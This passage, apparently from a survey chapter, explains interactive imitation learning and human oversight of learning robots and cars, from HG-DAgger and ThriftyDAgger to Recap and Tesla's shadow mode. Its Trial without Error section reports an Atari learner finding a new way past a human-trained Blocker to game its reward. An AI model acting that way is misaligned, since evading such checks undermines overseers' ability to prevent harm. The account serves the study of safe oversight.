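The measured advantage was smaller. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* reports that STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several of four simulated walking and running tasks. It gained least on the easier tasks. On one task, it could still be worthwhile if each label took three times as much effort as a label for cloning. That margin could easily disappear with human experts. The drone pilot who labelled recordings at a third of normal speed was already spending three times as long on each label as he would have in flight.

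STAGGER also saves the expert's time by making the learner act far more. Collecting a thousand labels takes a thousand rollouts, many of them by a poor policy, whereas a thousand demonstration steps can come from a single safe drive. This hardly matters in a simulator, but for a real car a variant called WARM-STAGGER is more attractive, because it rules out every policy that contradicts an existing set of demonstrations before letting the learner drive. Its guarantee is not much worse than with either source of data alone, and in a constructed example it needs less labelling than either.

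### When the learner has to act

Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A cloned policy has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong, reach the resulting state, and learn the simple correction.

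Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalized this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. An expert might switch between two equally good lanes in a pattern too complex for a small network to copy. The network may still be able to represent the expert's value function, which measures how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. They proved that being able to represent this function is enough for a learner that can query the expert during its own rollouts, but not in general for one that has only demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, their method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

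Unreliable experts are another reason to let the learner act. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who sometimes slips and takes a wrong action, and a learner that should act as she does when she doesn't slip. If she slips at 5% of steps, only about one demonstration in 170 is free of slips over 100 steps, and one in 29,000 over 200. They proved that the number of demonstrations required can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. When the learner acts and the expert only says what she would do next, a slip spoils one label but doesn't affect where the car goes. The number of rollouts needed then grows no faster than about T², at least when the learner knows what kind of slips to expect.

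The learner therefore doesn't need to act during training if it can copy the expert, the expert is consistent, and small errors either fade on their own or appear in the demonstrations along with their corrections. The case for letting it act is much stronger if its network is too limited to copy the expert, if the expert's mistakes would spoil long demonstrations, or if the machine is unstable and nobody can safely disturb the expert's controls. Scarce expert time is also a reason to let the learner act, provided that failed rollouts have only minor consequences.

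The guarantees for cloning also assume that the trained policy starts from the same range of situations as the demonstrations. That assumption did not hold for ALVINN's dirt road. Adding noise to the steering would have taught the network to recover from a swerve, but the ditch would still have been on the right in every training image.

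## A human decides when the learner may steer

When a learner has to act in order to learn, a *gating* rule determines at each moment whether the learner or the expert acts. DAgger uses a weighted coin toss, which ignores the road ahead. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a human driver decide instead, and tested the method on a full-sized car.

They objected to the coin toss partly because it lets a half-trained policy drive a real vehicle, and partly because it affects how the expert drives. People steer by feeling how the car responds, and the drone pilot had already struggled with a joystick that had no effect. When beta is above 0, the expert's commands take effect only some of the time, so the car seems to respond late. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier findings that people adapt their behaviour to such delays, and that pilots overcorrect when they sense a control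 system working against them. The learner may then copy a way of driving that the expert would never use if she had full control of the car.

Raising beta improves the labels and makes the drive safer, but brings back the weaknesses of cloning. It is unclear how to choose the right value for a new task in advance, or whether a satisfactory one always exists. Finding it by trial and error on a real car would mean letting bad policies drive it.

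### Taking the wheel and giving it back

In HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, the learner drives until the expert judges that the car has got into an unsafe situation. She takes over, brings the car back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. If P is the set of situations she considers safe, the rule is

g = 0 inside P, and g = 1 outside it

action = g × (expert's action) + (1 − g) × (learner's action)

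Nobody writes P down, since it is whatever the expert is willing to tolerate. The computer keeps her actions only from periods when g is 1. After each round it adds them to all the earlier data and trains a new policy, as DAgger does.

HG-DAgger's data contain no correct actions for the moments before a takeover. DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every situation the learner reaches, so it does not directly cover HG-DAgger. The data are closer to the recoveries that DART produces by disturbing the supervisor's controls, except that in HG-DAgger the learner's own errors determine where each recovery begins.

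Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to predict where the finished policy would do badly. The learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained for the same task. Their outputs are nearly the same in familiar situations and tend to spread apart where training data are scarce. Kelly and colleagues call this spread "doubt" and define it as √(v₁² + v₂²), where v₁ is the variance of the networks' steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speed commands. Each time the expert takes over, the computer logs the doubt at that moment. The threshold for predicting poor performance is the mean of the last quarter of these values (the last 10 of 40, for example), which come from the policies that most resemble the finished one. The threshold played no part in training, but they suggest that a later system could switch to a more cautious controller whenever doubt rises above it.

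### A real car among imaginary obstacles

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with an obstacle about every 30 metres in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received its own car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane, so it did not have to interpret camera images. On the real vehicle, the road and the parked cars were simulated, and the expert could see them while she drove with an auxiliary wheel and pedals. She took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Because the vehicle itself was real, a separate safety driver monitored it throughout.

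Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained to imitate 10,000 expert actions. Each method then ran for five more rounds. Every round added 2,000 expert actions, except HG-DAgger's last, which added fewer because the expert seldom needed to take over by then.

In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels were getting worse as the expert lost control more often. Their settings may have made this problem unusually bad. Beta started at 0.85 and shrank by 15% a round, so it was still about 0.44 in the fifth, when control passed between human and machine at nearly half of all steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence against constant switching, but weaker evidence about the version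 of DAgger that Ross and colleagues used in the kart game, where the learner kept control from the second round on.

To test the doubt threshold, Kelly and colleagues ran the finished policy in the simulator from two groups of starting positions, drawn from the same range of speeds, headings and distances. Doubt was below the threshold in one group and above it in the other. They treat the region below the threshold as an estimate of the permitted set P.

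| Starting position | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 seconds |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 seconds |

The policy had 12 times as many collisions and 20 times as many departures when it started beyond the threshold as when it started within it. The threshold is therefore useful as a warning, but it does not assure safety, because even from starts within it the policy hit something about once every 1.6 kilometres.

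On the real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also about 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, by a measure of how much two distributions overlap. The rates imply that cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, over five obstacle layouts, so a difference of one collision is weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues present these results as a reason for further trials rather than as statistical proof.

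They also note in a footnote that the method is unsuitable wherever the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. In their simulations the car started at 4 to 5 metres per second, and at that speed it travels at most 5 metres during a one-second delay. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, it travels 30 metres. The expert must also keep watching for as long as the learner drives, and attention can lapse, as later road tests of self-driving cars showed.

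### Letting the machine ask for help

If a program could tell when the learner needed help, the supervisor could do something else in the meantime. A needless request wastes a little of the supervisor's time, but missing a real danger is much worse because nobody may be watching.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger two years before HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger adds a second network, the safety policy, which estimates from the camera image, without asking the expert, whether the learner's steering angle will differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. When it predicts that the angles will differ by more than that, the expert drives, and only those frames go into the training set. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy that drove poorly alone completed its test laps perfectly when the safety policy could hand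 control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner could drive the laps alone.

The expert in that experiment was a program that had access to the exact positions of all the cars and could take control instantly. A human needs advance warning, so Zhang and Cho trained another safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead. They report a similar trend.

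Disagreement is an imperfect measure of danger, because an error that is harmless on an open road may be fatal beside a wall. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) added a second condition, so that the learner may act only if its action is close to the expert's and its ensemble's predictions also vary little. They reason that experts keep their distance from danger, so unfamiliar situations are more likely to be dangerous.

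The comparison used a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance upright. In 30 repetitions of six rounds each, a single doubt threshold, chosen in advance, always kept the pendulum within the region from which the expert could recover. Both disagreement thresholds tested allowed failures, because the networks sometimes agreed with the expert by chance in unfamiliar states, some of them dangerous, and the disagreement rule let them act there.

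As *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later variant, points out, EnsembleDAgger still needs the expert to supply an action at every step so that the program can compare it with the learner's. For a human, this brings back the problem of steering a car that may not respond. Menda and colleagues also gave no method for choosing the thresholds. HG-DAgger's log of takeovers was meant to provide one.

Familiar situations can be dangerous too. A robot threading a ring over a peg may have reached the peg hundreds of times and still jam the ring against its side. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore has the robot ask for help when a situation is either novel or risky. Novelty is again the variance of an ensemble. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task from there, with later success counting for less. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps,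 and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that about 1% of the situations the robot has already met would exceed each one. The robot regains control once its proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk has fallen below its median.

On a simulated version of the ring task, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and plain cloning. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than HG-DAgger, but each interruption lasted much longer. In successful training runs, the human performed about 44 actions on average with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from more human data.

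Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots, which made the saving in attention easier to see. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three robots continuously, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests for help. One person cannot watch three robots closely, so human gating gets worse as the number of robots grows.

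Later tests found faults in these rules. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a case in a driving simulator in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert judged that an intervention was necessary, but the ensemble's uncertainty did not trigger one. On a bend that a better-trained learner could handle, the uncertainty triggered a request for help anyway. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

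Cai and colleagues instead train a network to imitate the expert's decisions about when to intervene. The expert supervises the first two runs in the ordinary way. From these, the network learns to assign −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any learner action that differs substantially from the expert's in the same situation. It also passes these scores back to earlier moments, so that it can request help before the learner makes a mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions score high, so the network requests help less often.

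With the same allowance of 2,000 steps of expert involvement, this method reached an 82% success rate, close to the expert's own 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. Every step the expert watched counted against HG-DAgger's allowance, so its learner drove only 2,000 steps in all. ThriftyDAgger's learner drove 9,500 steps and received about twice as many expert actions, but did no better. In this test, then, human-style gating led to expert help at much more useful moments than gating based on novelty and risk did. However, the experts were neural networks, which do not tire, react late or misjudge a situation as people do.

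*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots in the real world, notes that most systems still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. Its method gives these tasks to a second learning program, which also decides when to return control, and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

### Blocking the disastrous action

A human who takes over slightly late may still produce a useful recovery, but if the mistake would kill someone, the human must always take over in time. Preventing such mistakes is hardest in *reinforcement learning*, where the learner has no expert to copy. It tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward, a numerical score. Without prior knowledge, it finds out that an action is disastrous only by trying that action or a similar one.

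In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a human between the learner and the game. At every frame, the human saw the action the learner was about to take. If the action was catastrophic, the human substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on the human's decisions. Once the Blocker did well on decisions held back from its training, it permanently replaced the human.

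Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. The learner was not allowed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid each of these events at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Two of the researchers oversaw the learner for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down to give them time to react.

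Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other learners to enter the forbidden zone, including a learner trained to seek it out.

A learner that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but was not prevented from causing one, kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of the penalty, and its network gradually forgets the penalty as it trains on other things. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the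 researchers froze the network and made it always choose its most probable action.

Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data apparently included too few similar cases for it to detect this, and the death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

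The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight, but the aim had been zero. A learner that gains more reward by getting past the Blocker is in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, so good results early in training are weak evidence of good results later.

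Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = (time to judge one frame) × (frames per attempted catastrophe) × (attempts needed to train the Blocker)

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. At first the learner headed for the forbidden zone about once every 166 frames. After it had learned to avoid the zone, it did so only about once every 100,000 frames. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. This kind of oversight takes more human time when the learner is safer, because the human has to wait longer for each mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, watching the learner until it had reached all the ledges would take at least a year.

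The method therefore works only if a person can recognise a disaster just before it happens, the environment is slow enough for the person to react, and the Blocker makes almost no mistakes even as the learner changes. Saunders and colleagues suggest making the learner seek out catastrophes early, while the human is there to block them, and having it learn a model of its environment so that it could predict a disaster without attempting one.

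### Judging accidents that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) developed the second suggestion into a method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. One neural network learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. A program uses it to generate imaginary runs, and a person marks what happens in them as good, unsafe or neutral. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgements. The learner then acts in the real environment, using both networks to plan ahead.

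The program selects four kinds of imaginary runs. The first kind are runs that an ensemble of reward models rates differently, since the person's answer there is most likely to change something. The second are runs that the reward model rates very highly, to catch cases where the rating is too high. The third are runs that it rates very badly, to check that it identifies danger correctly. The fourth are runs unlike anything the person has judged so far.

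In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state and the learner never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment produced learners that failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to show this difference. The learner started far from the trap during training and rarely encountered it, but started nearby in the test. The "person" was a program that always answered correctly. The first network was trained on random actions, which can themselves lead into unsafe states, although the same network can then be reused for many tasks.

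*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The learner had a first-person view of a simulated 3D arena, where it had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and their recordings trained the network that generated imaginary video. Contractors spent only 10 hours judging the video. For each short clip, they drew a curve showing how well things were going from moment to moment, with negative values near the edge.

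A standard reinforcement learner eventually collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. The ReQueST learner collected two on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. All of those falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the training without the recordings that contained a fall, the finished learner was about as safe as before, so near misses were enough to teach it where the danger was.

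ReQueST replaced nearly all of the learner's dangerous practice, but the learner missed one apple in three and the method took 170 hours of human work. Most of that work was exploration, which must cover the whole environment and not only the route to the apples. Twenty people could share it because anyone can walk around an arena. Sharing the work would be harder with a helicopter, which few people can fly safely and even fewer can fly through aerobatics. The method also needs accurate imaginary video, which comma.ai's learned simulator did not always produce.

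A person must also be able to recognise danger in the video. Rahtz and colleagues expect this to become harder if future systems find subtle ways to interfere with their own reward signals. Some accidents also have no near misses. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant its grip opens. For such cases, the researchers suggest recording people dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain.

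## Robots that practise in homes and factories

A robot arm learning to fold laundry will spoil many folds, but someone can shake out the shirt and let it try again. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a method they call Recap to train robots partly on the robots' own attempts at folding clothes, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs short chunks of motor commands. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Physical Intelligence's plain-language account of the work, *π*0.6* (2025), reports that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

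### How Recap works

Training for a new task begins with demonstrations of that task, which give the robot a policy good enough to start practising. Each later round has three steps:

1. The robots attempt the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts a teleoperator, who controls the arms remotely, watches and takes over when something goes wrong, as in HG-DAgger.
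2. A second network, the *value function*, trains on all the attempts so far. It learns to predict from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing.
3. The policy trains on the same attempts, with a label on each action that tells it whether the action was better or worse than expected.

Step 2 is there because a mistake may not cause trouble until later. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot that picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle may then struggle to lock it into the espresso machine. The value function has to identify the grip as the mistake.

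Every step of an attempt costs 1, and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty at the end. The value of a situation is minus the predicted cost from there onwards, so a robot sure to finish in 1,000 steps has a value of −1,000. The *advantage* of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next 50 steps:

advantage = (value 50 steps later) − 50 − (value now)

If the value goes from −1,000 to −950 in 50 steps, the robot has progressed as the network predicted and the advantage is 0. If it reaches −930, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in those 50, and the advantage is +20. A bad grip might lower the value to −1,300, which makes the advantage −350 some time before the failure itself.

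Actions with an advantage above a cut-off are labelled "positive" and the others "negative". The label is part of the policy's written input during training, so the policy learns to produce both kinds of action and to tell them apart. When the robot is working, the label is always "positive". Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own runs counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised the cut-off so that only about 10% did. A teleoperator's corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

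A policy can learn from its own bad attempts. A robot that spills the coffee at the last moment may have ground and pressed the beans perfectly, and discarding the whole run would lose that part. The value function also needs examples of failure to learn to predict it. The attempts must be labelled, however, because copying them without labels would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. *HELP* (2026), a study of robot training at scale, describes the same dilemma, in which unedited runs can teach avoidable failures but discarding every imperfect run loses the recoveries in it.

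Amin and colleagues compared Recap with two other methods on folding T-shirts and shorts, giving each method the same data. One, which puts little weight on poor actions, reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy folded much more slowly than Recap's. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also performed far worse than Recap. Much of the data came from older versions of the policy, and PPO stayed stable on such off-policy data only when the researchers limited it to very small updates.

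### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Each robot had two arms fixed in one place, with a camera between them and one on each wrist. The results in the table are either success rates or changes relative to the same model trained only on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task and time limit | Robot's own runs | Runs with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
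| Eleven kinds of laundry, 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Folding, labelling and stacking a box, 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round, then about doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

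For the varied laundry task, the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. This was the only task whose final success rate stayed below about 90%. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes for chocolates in a working factory. These demonstrations show that the system can keep working for long periods, but the paper doesn't compare them with anything.

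The researchers tested the robots in the same settings where the robots had practised. This is the right test for a factory that wants one job done, but it does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to a different espresso machine. The experiments show that practice improved a robot trained on demonstrations. They do not show whether the same number of hours of new demonstrations would have done as well, because the researchers did not make that comparison.

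### Separating practice from correction

The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that practice alone helps, because nobody corrected the robot. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made it faster. Amin and colleagues found it hard to give corrections on this task once the robot worked at nearly the expert's speed. A teleoperator can step in to fix a crumpled shirt, but interrupting the robot is a poor way to show it how to fold slightly faster.

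The other three tasks combined practice with corrections. The conference version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds a model trained without the robot's own runs, which did worse than the full method. However, this comparison used T-shirts and shorts, the task for which the earlier version reports no corrections, so it is unclear which corrections the reduced model learned from. Neither version includes the opposite test, training without corrections, for espresso, boxes or varied laundry. The researchers say that the relative usefulness of the two sources depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

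Another experiment shows that Recap can remove a specific fault, but not that practice alone was enough to do it. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Both versions of the paper describe this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 runs with corrections for the same experiment.

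Experiments with larger groups of robots may show how much robots can improve through practice alone. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) combined autonomous runs and human interventions from 16 two-armed robots, and a single policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) is a more direct test because it used up to 96 robots with no further expert actions.

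### What people teach when they take over

Recap treats every human correction as a good action. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a person taking over disrupts the task and even experts' corrections vary in quality. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the simplification is considerable.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. Simulated supervisors, which researchers often use in place of people, typically react to a single bad action. The people took over when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and its latest action was hardly worse at those moments than at others. Their corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations. Some corrections probably followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object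 from the left instead of the right, and a policy that copies both strategies can fail to follow either consistently.

Their method therefore uses corrections as hints about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for an action that a person took over to perform, but whether it keeps using that action depends on whether it succeeds at the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of the bonus back to the earlier actions that made the takeover necessary, and so reward the robot for its mistakes. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping a separate value estimate that ignores the bonus. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A comparison method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never succeeded.

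Human corrections may be even harder to use on humanoid robots with many-jointed hands. When an operator takes over, their posture may not match the robot's and they need time to adapt, so *ROVE* (2026) treats recordings of corrections as a mixture of useful recovery and noise.

A human takeover also changes which situations are recorded. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) wanted a detector that would switch on a small adjustment to a robot's movements whenever it needed one. They trained one detector on the states during human corrections, and it fired in none of ten autonomous runs. A detector trained on the five states just before each correction fired in all ten. The first detector probably failed because a person's help puts the robot in situations it seldom reaches alone, a case of distribution shift. The second detector's result shows only that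 it fired at some point in each run. On one task, inserting a marker into a groove, it anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections in runs it had not trained on.

Singh and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the adjustment. Across three tasks, the robot succeeded in 12 of 36 trials with no adjustment and in 11 when it copied the human corrections. It succeeded in 27 when it learned adjustments by reinforcement learning, using the corrections only to decide when to act and in which directions to explore. Copying reduced success most in a tray-stacking task, from 7 of 12 trials to 3. A movement that got the robot out of one awkward position could easily be wrong in the next, but some of the gap may have another cause, because the copying method could move all seven joints freely while the other was confined to two or three combined directions.

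### Taking over before the mistake

An operator who sees only what the robot is doing will often intervene after an error has begun. The recording then contains a lot of backing up and retrying, and the robot may learn to do this when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's next second and a half of planned motion in the air above the table, so she can take over before the robot carries out a bad plan. While she has control, the policy keeps proposing movements without executing them, and she hands back control when a proposal looks right. Training then teaches the policy to prefer what she did over the plans she rejected.

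With five correction episodes per condition, training on early corrections raised average success from 44.0% under HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a pretrained vision-language-action model. Robots trained this way also made about a tenth as many needless recovery movements.

The preview alone was not enough. When the robot copied the corrections, early ones gave the same success rate as late ones on one task, a lower rate on another and higher rates on the other two. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections did better than copying either kind alone, averaging 52% over the four tasks. The full method averaged 54% in the same experiment, so much of its advantage over HG-DAgger disappears when the copying robot gets a better mix of data. A robot that learns by copying apparently needs some examples of recovery, which is why DART disturbs its supervisor's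 controls. The same mixture cut the average success rate of the policy that learned from rejected plans to 12%.

### Choosing where to practise

As a robot improves, its supervisor spends more time watching successful runs, which Saunders and colleagues also found with their Atari learners. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mulligan* that the remaining failures can be highly concentrated. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, yet 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions are equally common, the policy failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and under 1% elsewhere. An operator who places the objects at random therefore spends three-quarters of her time on positions where there is almost nothing to correct.

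The Mulligan method starts some of each round's runs from the exact positions where the last policy failed. The rest start as far as possible from any position already tried, in case other weak spots remain. After finishing a correction, the operator can also put everything back and demonstrate the whole task from the same start. If the robot drops a nut on the way to a peg, for example, the correction shows it how to pick the nut up again, while the full demonstration teaches the more useful lesson of how to carry the nut without dropping it. On a task of inserting a marker into a holder, these extra demonstrations raised success after one round from 14% to 38%, but the advantage had gone by the second round.

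This method also learns from failed runs, but differently from Recap. One network, trained only on human actions, proposes several movements, and a second network, trained on every run, picks the most promising. Adding the robot's own successful actions to the first network's data lowered success by 3.4 percentage points in simulation. This does not necessarily contradict Recap, where labels mark which actions the policy should prefer. With both the chosen starting positions and the second network, final success on three real tasks was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger.

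### What a mistake costs

In the espresso task, the critical mistakes were spilling the coffee and dropping the portafilter. In box assembly, most failures were attempts that ran out of time. A bad attempt may waste some beans or ruin a sheet of cardboard, but a person then clears up and the next attempt starts afresh. Because the arms are fixed in place, a mistake can affect only what is near them. No expert could rescue a run after the coffee has spilled, but a person can restart the task with little effort or waste, which is nearly as good for practice as being able to recover.

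Ankile and colleagues found that a robot can do useful work while it learns. With an operator ready to take over, their robots completed 98% of 1,009 supervised runs, although the policy often performed poorly on its own and the method targeted situations the policy handled badly. The incomplete runs included some in which an object was knocked off the table and the operator could not retrieve it with the robot's arm.

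The larger demand is on people's time. If every box attempt had lasted the full ten minutes, one round of 960 would have taken 160 robot-hours, or more than 50 hours on each of three robots. Even when nobody is correcting the robot, Recap needs people to judge the results and reset the scene. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for people to watch by using a detector that compares each run with the human demonstrations and alerts an operator when it strays too far from all of them, so one operator can serve several robots. If a robot tips over a cup of marbles, it retraces its movements to an earlier position while a person gathers up the marbles, and the run continues from there.

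That detector was nearly 95% accurate, averaging its accuracy on failed runs and on successful ones. This is enough to let the operator look away when a missed failure usually means a mess on a table. It would be too low for a robot carrying boiling water past a child, and none of these experiments supports letting a robot practise such dangerous tasks.

Collecting the corrections without a robot would be cheaper. *HIL-UMI* (2026) tries this with a handheld device, because corrections on physical robots occupy both the machine and its operator and are hard to gather in many places at once. A person holding the device can demonstrate what to do near a likely mistake, but someone still has to know which mistakes the robot makes.

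## Tesla's shadow mode and supervised driving

A car practising on a public road can kill someone, whereas a bench-mounted robot arm practising on cardboard boxes poses little risk. Tesla has collected driving data from its customers' cars in two ways. In *shadow mode*, a person drives while the software computes what it would have done, without controlling the car. In supervised driving, which Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the software drives and the customer takes over when necessary.

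### What Tesla has said about shadow mode

Tesla gave its clearest description of shadow mode in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018. Tesla said that in shadow mode, features "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls" and provide data on how they would perform in real conditions. Hundreds of thousands of customers' cars ran features this way in normal use, which let Tesla compare new features with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with what human drivers did. Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2017, though it did test them elsewhere.

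Shadow mode was originally meant to count errors. According to *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'* (2016), the cars would gather statistics on the software's false positives and false negatives. A false positive might be an emergency stop that the software would have made for a patch of shade the driver rightly ignored. A false negative might be a pedestrian the driver braked for but the software would not have, or a crash the software would have done nothing to avoid.

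In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, describes a "data engine" in which engineers train a network, deploy it, find its errors, add them to the training data and start again. The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarises a more detailed account he gave in 2021. Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers, each of which made cars send back video of a particular kind of scene. Human annotators labelled the clips with help from radar and from neural networks too large to run in a car. After seven rounds in shadow mode, the dataset held a million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects.

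From those labels, the network learned to recognise what was on the road, not how to respond to it. Shadow mode suits training for recognition well because whether there is a lorry ahead does not depend on who is steering.

Commentators often describe a more ambitious system than Tesla's letter and Karpathy's descriptions establish. codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* presents a Tesla patent as the working design of the whole system, with small "trigger classifiers" that Tesla can send to its cars within minutes. The system Tesla runs may differ from the one in the patent. Others assume that every disagreement between driver and software, or every evasive swerve, triggers an upload and corrects the software. That would be a sensible design, but the letter and Karpathy's descriptions do not establish it. They also do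 not show how much of the software's steering and braking was learned from shadow mode.

### The human still chooses the next situation

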